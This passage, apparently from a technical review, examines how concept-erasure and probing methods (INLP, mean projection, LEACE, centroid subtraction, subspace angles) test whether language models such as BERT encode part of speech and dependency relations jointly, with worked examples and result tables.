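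Gold-label restoration also can't show whether two properties are intertwined. Suppose erasing dependency labels also erases part of speech. Restoring the gold dependency labels then brings back much of the part-of-speech information too, because a word with the determiner relation, for example, is almost certainly a determiner. Accuracy could recover completely even though the erasure had removed both properties.

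### Why probes remove too much

Part of the problem with INLP is that a probe may use directions unrelated to the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even in the best case, when each property has its own coordinates and those coordinates predict it perfectly.

Their proof concerns probes that put the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. The linear probes in amnesic probing are of this type, and logistic regression approaches the same solution with enough training. If a second property helps separate only the examples nearest the boundary, the probe gives it some weight, although this doesn't make the probe more accurate.

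For example, suppose the first neuron encodes part of speech (positive for verbs), the second encodes number (positive for plurals), and the four uses of "walk" have the vectors below. The two properties don't correlate, and each has its own neuron.

| Use | Original vector | After one round of INLP | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| they walk (verb, plural) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| she walks (verb, singular) | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) |
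| the walks (noun, plural) | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| the walk (noun, singular) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

A probe for part of speech could use the first neuron alone, which would put the nearest words at a distance of 1 from the boundary. Adding the two neurons together puts all four words 1.41 away, so the probe uses the sum. Projecting out that direction makes "they walk" and "the walk" identical, so no probe can then identify which of them is plural.

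A new probe can still classify three of the four words correctly by part of speech, so INLP removes the remaining direction as well. Erasing part of speech has now completely erased number. An experimenter who didn't know how the words were originally encoded might conclude that the two properties were intertwined in the model.

Kumar and colleagues also ran INLP on classifiers that didn't use the erased property. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the erased property was the presence of negation words such as "never", which are common in contradictions. They trained this classifier on examples that either all had negation words or all lacked them, so negation couldn't help it identify contradictions.

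Removing negation should therefore have had no effect. But whenever negation correlated with contradiction in the data used to erase it, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation. These experiments didn't involve part of speech or dependency relations, so they don't show how large the same error was in BERT.

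### Mean projection and LEACE

Mean projection erases a property using averages, as in the earlier example with z₁ and z₂, and needs no probe. With more than two labels, it compares the average for each label's words with the average for all the other words and projects out all the differences at once. In the "walk" example, the verbs average (2, 0) and the nouns (−2, 0), so mean projection sets the first neuron to zero and leaves number intact.

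In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues tested mean projection on gender. One projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. It also changed words' nearest neighbors less than INLP did.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, removes the same directions but changes the vectors less. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues prove that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average vector. A linear classifier's average output for a class equals its output for the class's average vector, so if all classes have the same average vector, they also get the same average output. Variation around that output can't lower the classifier's expected loss.

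Many transformations make the averages equal, and LEACE is the linear one (allowing for a constant shift) with the smallest average squared change:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. The matrix W rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally and independently in all directions, P keeps only the directions that correlate with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from the original vector.

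In the "walk" example, this turns (a, b) into (−b, b). Mean projection would set the first neuron to zero, but LEACE sets it to its best linear estimate from grammatical number. The neuron no longer contains information about part of speech, and the average squared change is 4, compared with 5 for mean projection.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers that minimise a standard type of loss, and only the data used to compute the averages. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank examples by the erased property. In case A of the example with z₁ and z₂, a nonlinear probe could recover the property perfectly.

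INLP and LEACE target only linear information, which matters because BERT's layers are nonlinear. When Elazar and colleagues used INLP to erase coarse part of speech at one of the first seven layers, new probes on later layers could predict it again, with accuracy only 6–13 points below normal. LEACE could leave similar traces. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no one can feasibly hide a property from nonlinear classifiers without damaging other information, unless they know in detail how the data was generated.

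LEACE and mean projection also can't distinguish a property from others that correlate with it in the text, which was the other problem in case A.

### The 2025 rerun

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with all three methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. (Fokkens and Sommerauer had also worked on the 2022 study of mean projection.) They covered dependency labels and both kinds of part of speech, but couldn't obtain the data for the other three properties. The table shows their results for visible words, with accuracies in percent.

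| Method | Property | Directions removed | After erasure | After random removal | After gold-label restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Dependency label | 779 | 8.74 | 4.67 | 87.06 |
| INLP | Fine part of speech | 765 | 14.60 | 4.86 | 92.23 |
| INLP | Coarse part of speech | 240 | 72.95 | 90.21 | 96.56 |
| Mean projection | Dependency label | 41 | 79.49 | 93.98 | 96.75 |
| Mean projection | Fine part of speech | 45 | 65.39 | 93.85 | 96.81 |
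| Mean projection | Coarse part of speech | 12 | 86.87 | 94.05 | 96.80 |
| LEACE | Dependency label | 41 | 86.82 | 93.71 | 96.58 |
| LEACE | Fine part of speech | 45 | 70.96 | 94.01 | 96.83 |
| LEACE | Coarse part of speech | 12 | 90.18 | 93.95 | 96.79 |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties. For fine part of speech, this reverses the original result. INLP needed 765 directions, up from 585 in the original, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to random factors in how it trains its probes. They conclude that INLP provides no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels or fine part of speech.

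However, the random control removed considerably more than INLP did, even though both removed 779 directions. In a space of 768 dimensions, 779 random directions almost certainly span every dimension, so removing them leaves the output layer with no information about the word. INLP's directions overlap much more, and removing them reduced the number of independent dimensions in the test vectors from 739 to 110. With this many directions, the control's greater damage therefore can't show whether INLP's directions are important.

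Mean projection and LEACE avoid this problem because they remove so few directions. Random removal hardly affected accuracy, while targeted removal lowered it for all three properties. New linear probes for the erased properties scored at most about four points above always guessing the most common label, so the methods hid the properties from linear probes.

The results also change which property appears to matter most. In the original experiment, erasing dependency labels reduced accuracy the most. With LEACE, accuracy falls by 23 points for fine part of speech, 7 for dependency labels and 4 for coarse part of speech. It makes sense that fine part of speech matters more than coarse, because the fine tags separate forms such as "walk" and "walks". The order was the same for masked words, where accuracy fell from 56.98% to 37.60% without fine part of speech, 48.20% without dependency labels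 and 50.44% without coarse part of speech. Random removal lowered it by less than half a point.

A fall in accuracy reflects both how much information the erasure removed and how much it changed the vectors. Mean projection and LEACE remove the same subspace, so they should leave the same information for a newly trained linear probe. Yet when dependency labels were erased, BERT's accuracy was 79.49% with mean projection and 86.82% with LEACE. BERT's output layer was trained on the original vectors, and LEACE keeps the altered vectors closer to them, with an average cosine of 0.92 compared with 0.83 for mean projection.

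Gold-label restoration reached over 96% with both methods, compared with 87% for dependency labels under INLP. This fits the idea that the newer methods remove little besides the property. But the control also retrains the output layer, which may learn to use the many directions that remain. Retraining on the erased vectors without gold labels would show how much of the recovery comes from the labels.

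Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run, although they say the tests they repeated gave similar results. The large differences between INLP and the other methods are unlikely to be due to chance, but some of the small differences between mean projection and LEACE could be.

### Erasing part of speech from every layer

Later layers can recover an erased property, so Belrose and colleagues also erased part of speech from layers other than the final one. They first erased it from one layer of BERT at a time, using 18 coarse tags. LEACE removed 17 dimensions from a layer, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360. INLP did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues also found the largest effect at layer 11 for visible words, after subtracting the effect of removing random directions.

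Belrose and colleagues then used LEACE to erase part of speech from the input to every layer of two families of GPT-type models, Pythia and Meta's LLaMA. They started with the first layer and computed each later erasure after applying the earlier ones, because changing an early layer also changes the vectors that later layers compute.

The table shows how well some of the models predicted text afterwards, in bits per byte, where lower is better. The orthogonal projection is a multi-class version of mean projection. The last row shows the result of guessing from word frequency alone.

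| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| Orthogonal projection | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Word frequency only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues see this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. Erasing random directions did almost no harm, which supports their view. But after LEACE, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a model that uses only word frequencies. A model that lacked only part of speech should do better, because it could still use the topic and the preceding words. Some of the harm probably occurs because the altered vectors are unlike any that the later layers received in training. The erased directions do matter, but the results probably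 exaggerate how much the model depends on part of speech.

### What happens to a second property

Word prediction can't show whether erasing part of speech damages the encoding of dependency relations. That requires probing for dependency relations after erasing part of speech. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, although both of their properties were grammatical numbers.

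They used sentences such as "The boy with the keys locks the door" and masked the verb. They altered BERT's vector for the masked verb to remove the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and checked what happened to the number of the intervening noun ("keys"). For these checks, they trained separate probes on data in which the two nouns' numbers didn't correlate.

Completeness measures how thoroughly the method removed or changed the target property. If erasure is complete, the checking probe gives singular and plural equal probability. If d is the distance between the probability of plural and one half, completeness is 1 − 2d, averaged over the test words. Selectivity measures how little the checking probe's output for the other property changes, with 1 meaning no change. This differs from the control-task selectivity of Hewitt and Liang. The table shows some results for BERT's last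 layer, at the setting that gave each method the best balance between the two scores.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | projects out successive probe directions | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE | searches for a small subspace to remove | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep | uses INLP's probes to switch singular and plural | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM | uses a nonlinear probe to switch singular and plural | 0.89 | 0.40 |

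INLP's completeness of 0.33 means the checking probe was still about 83% confident, on average, in either singular or plural. More rounds of INLP would have removed more directions, but Canby and colleagues found that stronger interventions eventually do more damage to the other property, which they describe as a trade-off between completeness and selectivity. No method scored well on both at every layer.

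AlterRep did much better than INLP even though it uses the same probes. Canby and colleagues suggest this is because a switched vector resembles a real one. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives a normal sentence, but every English noun has a number. The checking probes had not been trained on vectors with the number removed, so their confident predictions don't mean that the number was still there. A probe retrained on the erased vectors would be a clearer test. Canby and colleagues did not test LEACE.

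The selectivity of 0.78 shows that erasing the subject's grammatical number also changed the probe's predictions about the other noun. It doesn't show that BERT encodes the two nouns' numbers in overlapping directions, because the natural correlation between them could have skewed the directions that INLP removed. Canby and colleagues balanced the data for the checking probes but deliberately kept this correlation in the data for the erasure.

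The most direct way to test whether BERT intertwines part of speech and dependency relations would be to erase part of speech and then train a new probe for dependency labels. None of the five papers by Elazar, Dobrzeniecka, Belrose, Kumar, Canby and their colleagues reports this test. Elazar's and Dobrzeniecka's teams erased the two properties separately, and after each erasure they probed again only for the property they had erased.

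All the components for such a test exist. LEACE could remove coarse part of speech by erasing at most 11 directions, and a control could erase the same number of random directions. To keep the correlation between part of speech and dependency relation in the text from distorting the result, one would test the new probe within a single part of speech and compute the erasure from data in which nouns and verbs have as similar a mix of relations as the grammar allows.

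*Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, a later method that gives the same linear guarantee as LEACE but also preserves the covariance between the representation and a second label. With SPLINCE, a researcher could erase part of speech while protecting dependency labels, and then test whether BERT still predicts words well. This wouldn't show whether the two properties are intertwined, because SPLINCE is designed to prevent the damage that a test of this would need to measure.

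## Testing whether part of speech and dependency labels share an encoding

Starace and colleagues came closer than the amnesic probing experiments to testing whether part of speech and dependency relations share an encoding. They subtracted the average vector of one category, such as adverbs, from the vectors of words in another category, and measured how much a probe's accuracy on those words dropped. In RoBERTa, the probe lost 97% of its accuracy on adverbial modifiers when the adverb average was subtracted. However, most adverbial modifiers are adverbs, and the subtraction also removes whatever all words have in common, so a large drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model encodes the two properties together.

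*Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein et al., 2023) compares subspaces directly and finds that those for part of speech and dependency relations are very similar, especially early in training. Correlation between the labels could explain part of this similarity.

### How the subtraction test works

Starace and colleagues studied the base versions of RoBERTa and XLM-R, a related model that covers 100 languages. Both have 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. They took their sentences from Universal Dependencies treebanks for English, Italian and Greek.

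Their probe is a small neural network with two linear layers and a nonlinear function between them. As usual, it takes one word's vector to predict part of speech, and the joined vectors of a head and its dependent to predict their dependency relation. They left out the root of each sentence because it has no head.

With RoBERTa, the probe reached 95.6% accuracy on part of speech and 90.9% on relations. With XLM-R, it reached 95.5–97.9% on part of speech and 91.4–94.8% on relations, depending on the language. Control-task selectivity for part of speech was 33 points.

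The average vector of a category, which they call its centroid, is

uₜ = (1/|Vₜ|) Σ v, summed over all v in Vₜ

where Vₜ is the set of vectors in the validation data that the probe labels as category t. For a relation, they average the joined vectors of head and dependent in the same way.

They then subtract uₜ from the vector of every word in a target category and run the probe again. If the model encodes verbs and nouns independently, subtracting the verb average should lower the probe's accuracy on verbs but not on nouns. If accuracy on nouns also falls, they take this as evidence of joint encoding. They report relative drops, so a fall from 90% to 45% counts as a 50% drop.

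To apply a part-of-speech average to relations, the researchers subtract it from only the dependent's half of the joined vector. They expect the dependent to hold most of the information about a relation, since a word has one head but can have several dependents. To apply a relation's average to single words, they subtract only the dependent's half of that average from each word's vector.

To choose the layer, they took the most accurate quarter of the settings they tried and picked the one where subtracting a category's average caused the largest drop on that category's own words. For RoBERTa, this was layer 3.

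As a baseline, they subtracted random vectors, which left accuracy almost unchanged.

### Results in RoBERTa

The table shows some of the drops Starace and colleagues report. The case relation links an adposition to the noun it introduces, such as "in" to "town" in the phrase "in town".

| Average subtracted | Words tested | Relative drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliaries | Verbs | 53% |
| Verbs | Auxiliaries | 11% |
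| Determiners | Nouns | 2% |
| Adverbs | Adverbial modifiers | 97% |
| Adpositions | Case relation | 55% |
| Case relation | Adpositions | 84% |

Some related pairs showed almost no effect. Subtracting determiners hardly affected nouns, for example, even though determiners modify nouns.

They had expected symmetric drops for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and asymmetric ones for small classes of function words. Adjectives and adverbs caused similar drops in each other (21% and 29%), but most other pairs were asymmetric regardless of the kind of word. They suggest that the asymmetry between verbs and auxiliaries reflects grammatical function, because auxiliaries modify verbs but generally not vice versa.

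When repeated with larger versions of RoBERTa and XLM-R, the part-of-speech experiment showed similar but generally weaker patterns, although a few drops were as large as those in the smaller models or larger.

### Results in three languages

Many of the patterns also appeared in XLM-R. Subtracting adjectives lowered accuracy on adverbs by 31% in English, 44% in Italian and 40% in Greek. Other patterns differed between languages. Subtracting verbs lowered accuracy on adjectives by 63% in Italian, but only 26% in English and 18% in Greek. Starace and colleagues suggest that this is because Italian adjectives often follow the noun, in positions similar to those of verbs, especially past participles.

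The languages differ most on the subject relation. Subtracting the pronoun average lowered accuracy on this relation by 56% in English, but only by 5% and 2% in the other two languages. Starace and colleagues call the small effect in those two languages surprising but don't explain it.

One likely explanation is that Italian and Greek speakers usually leave out subject pronouns, whereas most subjects in the English Web Treebank are pronouns. If most subjects in the Italian and Greek treebanks are nouns, then subtracting the pronoun average should hardly affect them. XLM-R could then encode subjects the same way in all three languages, and the drop would depend only on which words are subjects. Measuring the drop separately for pronoun and noun subjects would test this.

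Starace and colleagues also subtracted averages computed in one language from representations of words in another. When they subtracted an English category's average from the representations of Italian words in the same category, accuracy typically fell by about 70%. They see this as evidence that XLM-R encodes parts of speech partly independently of language. They note that XLM-R's training text may mix languages or borrow words, which could have encouraged shared representations.

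### What a drop in accuracy can mean

Subtracting the same vector from every word's representation removes no information, though Starace and colleagues treat it as removing a category's information. The differences between words stay the same, and a new probe can do as well as the old one by adjusting its constant term. Unlike mean projection and LEACE, subtraction only moves the representations relative to the boundaries that the existing probe has learned. If the probe's accuracy drops, subtraction has moved many representations across a boundary.

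The test's result depends partly on the average of all word vectors. Starace and colleagues didn't first subtract this average from each vector, a step called centring, so a category's average combines the overall average with the category's difference from it. Only that difference is specific to the category, but the test subtracts both. The paper doesn't discuss this problem.

A small example shows how much it could matter. Suppose that each word's vector is (x, y), where x is 1 for verbs and −1 for nouns, and y is 4 for every word. A probe computes the score

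x + 0.5y − 2

and answers "verb" if the score is positive. It is always right, because 0.5y − 2 is zero for every word. Now take punctuation marks, which in this example have nothing in common with verbs except y, so that their average is (0, 4). Subtracting this average turns a verb into (1, 0), which has a score of −1, and the probe labels every verb as a noun. Nouns become (−1, 0), with a score of −3, so the probe still gets them right.

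Subtracting an unrelated category thus reduces accuracy on verbs to zero and leaves accuracy on nouns at 100%. The random baseline wouldn't reveal this problem. If the vectors had 768 dimensions and the probe used only two directions, a random vector of length 4 would typically change the score by only about 0.16, because it would be nearly perpendicular to both. The paper doesn't state how long its random vectors are. Subtracting the average of all words would be a better baseline. Another option is to subtract only the difference between a category's average and the overall average.

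Real models do have a large shared average. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, cite earlier evidence of this in transformers, the type of network that includes BERT and GPT, and centre their vectors before training probes. They also show that a linear probe can come to depend on the shared average when its constant term learns too slowly, because training then uses the average's direction as a substitute. They demonstrate this for probes that predict numbers, such as a word's frequency. Centring made little difference to their measurements for part of speech, so it's unclear how strongly the problem affects the probe for RoBERTa.

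The same problem weakens a check in Starace and colleagues' paper. They compared averages based on the probe's labels with averages based on the correct labels and found cosines of nearly 1. But if a large shared component dominates all the averages, even the averages for different categories will have a high cosine.

### Checking the drops against unrelated categories

If the shared average caused all the drops, a given target category should lose about the same accuracy whichever category's average is subtracted. As a rough check, the table shows the relative drops Starace and colleagues found for three English categories after subtracting averages computed from Italian.

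| Italian category subtracted | English verbs | English subordinating conjunctions | English adpositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same category as the target | 81% | 61% | 61% |
| Auxiliaries | 42% | 8% | 6% |
| Nouns | 14% | 46% | 4% |
| Numerals | 10% | 52% | 7% |
| Punctuation | 8% | 61% | 3% |
| Adpositions | 2% | 47% | 61% |
| Adverbs | 1% | 7% | 1% |

For verbs, auxiliaries caused a drop of 42%, and no other category apart from verbs themselves caused more than 14%. All the categories contain the shared average, so it can't explain this difference. English and Italian auxiliaries are also mostly different words, so XLM-R probably represents something that verbs and auxiliaries have in common.

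Subtracting Italian punctuation, however, hurt subordinating conjunctions, such as "because", as much as subtracting Italian subordinating conjunctions did, and subtracting numerals hurt them nearly as much. Punctuation and conjunctions might share an encoding because both separate clauses, but it's hard to see why numerals and conjunctions would. The drop here seems to reflect how close the target is to the probe's boundaries more than what the two categories share. The shared average doesn't fully explain the results either, because subtracting adverbs or auxiliaries had little effect.

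A small drop is also hard to interpret. Subtracting the Italian determiner average lowered accuracy on English determiners by only 9%. If subtracting a category's own average from another language has so little effect, we can't conclude much when subtracting other categories' averages also has little effect. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that the absence of a drop doesn't show that two categories have separate encodings.

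The asymmetry between verbs and auxiliaries need not reflect their grammatical functions. When two categories share directions in the representation, they share them equally, but the drops can still differ because one category's average vector may be longer or the other's words may lie closer to a boundary. The example with verbs and nouns produced a completely asymmetric result without any grammatical relation between them.

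### Categories that contain the same words

The most striking results, which connect parts of speech with relations, have another weakness. Most adverbial modifiers are adverbs, and the case relation applies mainly to adpositions. Subtracting the adverb average from adverbial modifiers is therefore close to subtracting a category's average from its own words. Starace and colleagues also chose the layers where that kind of subtraction does the most damage.

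A probe could label most adverbial modifiers correctly by identifying adverbs, even if the model encoded no dependency relations. Subtracting the adverb average would then sharply reduce the probe's accuracy. The 97% drop shows that the probe for this relation depends on what distinguishes adverbs, or on what adverbs share with all words, but it doesn't show that RoBERTa encodes part of speech and dependency relations jointly.

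Another problem with adpositions is that a few words, such as "of", "in" and "to", account for a large share of their occurrences. Their average vector therefore partly reflects those words, and subtracting it might mainly disrupt the probe's ability to recognise them.

Starace and colleagues chose such pairs deliberately, to test categories that rely on the same linguistic concept. Their example is that an adjectival modifier implies an adjective. They see this link as a reason to expect shared encoding. But we would also expect the link to cause a drop without shared encoding, so a drop in linked pairs can't show whether the encoding is shared.

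One could avoid this by comparing only nouns. Subject nouns and object nouns have the same part of speech, and subtracting the average vector of one group from that of the other cancels out the average of all words, so the difference depends on the relation. If adding or subtracting this difference made a probe confuse nouns with other parts of speech, that would be much better evidence that the two labels share an encoding. One could also remove the direction of this difference and train a new probe.

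Starace and colleagues also note that they studied only models that use the words on both sides of a given word, not models like GPT, and that they covered only three languages and two kinds of grammatical label. They call for further work on why some pairs of categories share information and others don't.

### Subspaces of nine tasks during training

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues avoid some of these problems by comparing the directions that probes use, without altering vectors. They also make this comparison at different points in training, which shows when the overlap appears.

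The researchers used MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models trained from five random starting points for two million steps. The earliest saved version after the start comes from step 20,000, when the models had already learned much of what the probes could detect. They therefore trained more models from the same starting points and saved 29 versions of each during the first 20,000 steps. This gave 290 models in total.

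On each model, they trained linear probes for nine tasks:

- part of speech
- dependency relations
- semantic tags, which classify words by their contribution to meaning
- names of people, places and so on
- coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing)
- topic
- sentiment
- question answering
- inference between sentences

Each probe takes a weighted mixture of all the layers as input and learns the weights. Training also favors probes that can be described in few bits, as Voita and Titov proposed.

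The columns of a probe's weight matrix span the subspace for its task. To compare tasks A and B, the researchers find matrices Q_A and Q_B whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces. The cosines of the principal angles are then the singular values of

Q_AᵀQ_B

The comparison can use different sentences for the two tasks. The part-of-speech labels came from the OntoNotes collection and the dependency labels from the English Web Treebank.

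The subspaces for part of speech and dependency relations were highly similar. The subspace for names overlapped with those for part of speech and semantic tags, but less with the one for dependency relations. The topic subspace was more distinct, though it overlapped somewhat with those for names and semantic tags. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues note that these similarities fit linguistic intuition.

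The probes improved most between training steps 1,000 and 10,000. The subspaces for related tasks became more similar early in training, from step 10,000 to step 100,000, and less similar towards the end. The researchers describe this as sharing followed by specialisation, in which the subspaces "disentangle".

The layers that the probes read from also diverged during training. Early on, all the tasks moved through the layers together. By about 500,000 steps, the grammatical tasks were in the middle layers, topic was lower, and sentiment and inference were higher. Part of the growing angle between a pair like topic and sentiment may therefore come from the probes reading different layers. This is less of a concern for part of speech and dependency relations, which both settled in the middle layers.

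### Whether the overlap belongs to the model

The pattern of similarities was already present at step 0, when the models had random weights. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues report that probes for part of speech scored over 60% on these models, probably because the probes memorised which label goes with which word. A probe that memorises adverbs and a probe that memorises adverbial modifiers must find mostly the same words, so they will use similar directions. The overlap at step 0 must therefore come from the labels and the words, and only the later change can be attributed to training.

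The later change could also have more than one cause. In case A of the earlier example with z₁ and z₂, the two correlated properties have perpendicular directions, but because of noise, each probe also uses the other property to predict its own. With a noise variance of 1, the directions of the two least-squares probes are about 50° apart. If the variance falls to 0.1, the other property helps less with prediction and the angle widens to about 81°. An experimenter would see the two subspaces separate even though the model's own directions were perpendicular throughout.

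Something like this may have happened in MultiBERTs. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that the number of bits needed to describe the part-of-speech labels kept falling after the probe's accuracy had levelled off, which suggests that the encoding kept getting cleaner. The specialisation they observed might then be partly a change in how much the probes rely on correlated properties, or it could be a real reorganisation of the model. We can't tell which from the angles alone.

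The angles for a single task are a useful comparison for the angles between tasks. During the steep phase of learning, a task's subspace moved by about 45° from one saved version to the next, and by the end of training it still moved by 5–20°. The subspaces for the same task in models with different random starting points were more than 80° apart. A direction found in one model is therefore of no use in another, but the models may still have learned the same grammar, since training from another starting point can encode the same information along different directions.

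Müller-Eberstein and colleagues say their study is correlational and that others should follow it up with interventions. They add that linear probes may miss more complex information and that larger GPT-type models may behave differently.

### Separation between parts of speech

In *Representations as Language*, Conklin and Smith (2024) also describe disentanglement during training, but they measure how well a model separates parts of speech from each other, such as nouns from verbs, not how well it separates part of speech from another property.

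They divide each neuron's activation range into equal bins and count how often the words with a given label fall into each bin. Disentanglement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between this distribution and the distribution for all the other labels. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. The final score is an average over neurons and labels.

This score doesn't show whether part of speech has neurons of its own. If part of speech and grammatical number have one neuron each, the divergence between verbs and nouns is 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, which gives an average of 0.5. In the orthogonal code for "walk", both neurons mix the two properties and each has a divergence of 0.5, so the average is also 0.5. Conklin and Smith acknowledge that measuring one neuron at a time limits what the method can detect about combinations of neurons.

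Their models are also small and aren't language models. They have three layers in total and vectors of 64, 128 or 256 numbers, and learn to translate sentences into logical formulas or database queries. Parts of speech became more separate between steps 100 and 1,000, while the models were learning the task. Across 100 training runs, models with more separate parts of speech tended to have lower error during this phase, with a rank correlation that peaked at −0.71, but the relationship disappeared after about step 600.

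Larger models ended up with less separation between parts of speech, although they did better on the tasks. They were better at separating pairs of neighbouring words, which suggests that they represented words more by their context. This need not conflict with the weaker drops that Starace and colleagues found in larger models, which might suggest that parts of speech share less there. A fixed probe's accuracy and the overlap between distributions in single neurons can easily change in different directions, and neither study measured both.

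### Learning both properties at the same time

Wang and colleagues also found subspaces for part of speech and dependency relations, in Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters at 19 points in training. To learn when training acts on each property, they computed how the model's prediction error at each point would change if its vectors changed slightly, and measured how much of this gradient lies in each property's subspace. They compared the result with what a random subspace of the same size would capture, then subtracted the result for a probe trained on arbitrary labels.

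For both properties, this measure mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000, then fell but stayed positive. In Pythia-410M, it had a single peak in every layer for part of speech and in 92% of layers for dependency relations. So the two properties seem to matter to the prediction error at about the same stage of training.

However, this timing doesn't show that part of speech and dependency labels share an encoding. Wang and colleagues' measure compares each subspace only with the gradient. If the gradient points along (1, 1), for example, perpendicular subspaces along (1, 0) and (0, 1) each capture half of its squared length. Wang and colleagues also caution that their measure doesn't show whether the model uses a property.

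## Splitting a word's representation into word, class and their combination

A model could represent "walk" as a verb by adding what all verbs share to what all uses of "walk" share. Houghton and colleagues tested six language models and found that the representation also has a part specific to the combination of word and class. For nouns and verbs, this part is larger than the part that belongs to the class. With the general noun–verb direction removed, a probe could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 90–94% accuracy. A single direction for "verb" therefore misses much of what changes when a word becomes a verb, although it's unclear how much of this remaining information the models use.

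### Composed forms and stored forms

The question comes from a long dispute about how people represent words. English speakers have to remember "went", but they could build "walked" from "walk" and "-ed". Some linguists hold that people store irregular forms and compose regular ones by rule, and that they may store some regular forms too but don't need to. Usage-based linguists hold that people store whatever forms they use often, including regular ones, and handle new words by analogy with stored ones.

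One way to test this is to measure how quickly people recognise plurals. If people compose "windows" from "window", their speed should depend on how common the word is overall, not on how common the plural is. *The Scope of Usage-Based Theory* (Ibbotson, 2013) describes an experiment with two lists of nouns that were equally frequent overall. Nouns on the first list, such as "island", occur mostly in the singular, while those on the second, such as "window", occur equally often in both forms. People recognised singulars faster from the first list and plurals faster from the second, as expected if people store the two forms separately.

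Pronunciation provides similar evidence. In *Use impacts morphological representation*, Bybee argues from sound change and experiments that speakers store even regular forms. Houghton and colleagues cite a related finding about English words that end in "t" or "d". Speakers often drop this final sound before a consonant, and they drop it more in words that frequently come before consonants, even when no consonant follows. They seem to store how they usually pronounce the word in context as well as its general form.

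Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models*, looked for phrases stored as wholes in language models. They trained probes to recognise the preposition "up" and applied them to phrases like "pick up". The "up" resembled the ordinary preposition less as the phrase became more frequent. This held for OLMo-3 7B and for three small OPT-BabyLM models, which they had trained on an amount of text closer to what a person encounters.

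Frequent phrases may also have more unusual meanings, which could make "up" look different even if the model does not store the phrases. The researchers therefore trained new probes to also recognise "up" inside words like "cup". The effect of frequency remained, but the effect of predictability (how likely "up" is after a given verb) disappeared in the smallest model and reversed in the 1.3-billion-parameter one.

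A model's predictions alone may not show whether it has learned abstract classes. Jian and Manning found that GPT-2 distinguished classes of verbs (for example, "give" and "sell" from "go" and "walk") about 50 training steps before it distinguished verbs within a class, and took this as evidence that it learns abstractions first. *Exemplars in Disguise* (Houghton and Kapatsinski, 2026) applied the same criteria to simulated learners that estimate each verb's next words only from that verb's occurrences. These learners do not represent classes, yet one of them appeared to learn classes first in 85% of runs.

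The two criteria explain this result. Classes count as detected when verbs from different classes differ more than verbs from the same class, however small the differences. Individual verbs count as detected only when the differences within a class exceed a fixed threshold. As predictions gradually move away from a uniform guess, the first criterion can be met while all the differences are still tiny. A second simulated learner could produce either order, depending on how strongly it reacted to single observations.

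Storing examples and abstracting from them may also be compatible. *Abstraction via exemplars?* (2023) gave BERT invented words with vectors based on the regions that different parts of speech occupy. Without further training, BERT could tell which invented words belonged in noun positions and which in verb positions, scoring 0.81. The paper concludes that a learner that encodes examples can still behave as if it had abstract categories.

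### Word, class and interaction

Houghton and colleagues look at the representations directly. For each word i and class c, they average the model's vectors over all the contexts in which the word has that class. They then write this average, M[i,c], as a sum:

M[i,c] = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i,c)

Here μ is the average of all these vectors. The word effect α(i) is the average for word i across its classes, minus μ, and the class effect β(c) is the average for class c across words, minus μ. The interaction γ(i,c) is what remains of the vector for word i in class c after subtracting μ, α(i) and β(c).

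Suppose one coordinate of the vector has the four averages in the table. Their overall average is 4. "Walk" averages 5 and "plan" averages 3, so their word effects are +1 and −1. The nouns average 2 and the verbs 6, so the class effects are −2 and +2.

| Use | Average M | μ | Word effect α | Class effect β | Interaction γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk (noun) | 2 | 4 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| walk (verb) | 8 | 4 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
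| plan (noun) | 2 | 4 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| plan (verb) | 4 | 4 | −1 | +2 | −1 |

With two classes, the interaction reflects how far each word's change between classes departs from the average change. Going from noun to verb raises "walk" by 6 and "plan" by 2, so the average change is 4 and each word departs from it by 2. If every word changed by the same amount, the interaction would be zero.

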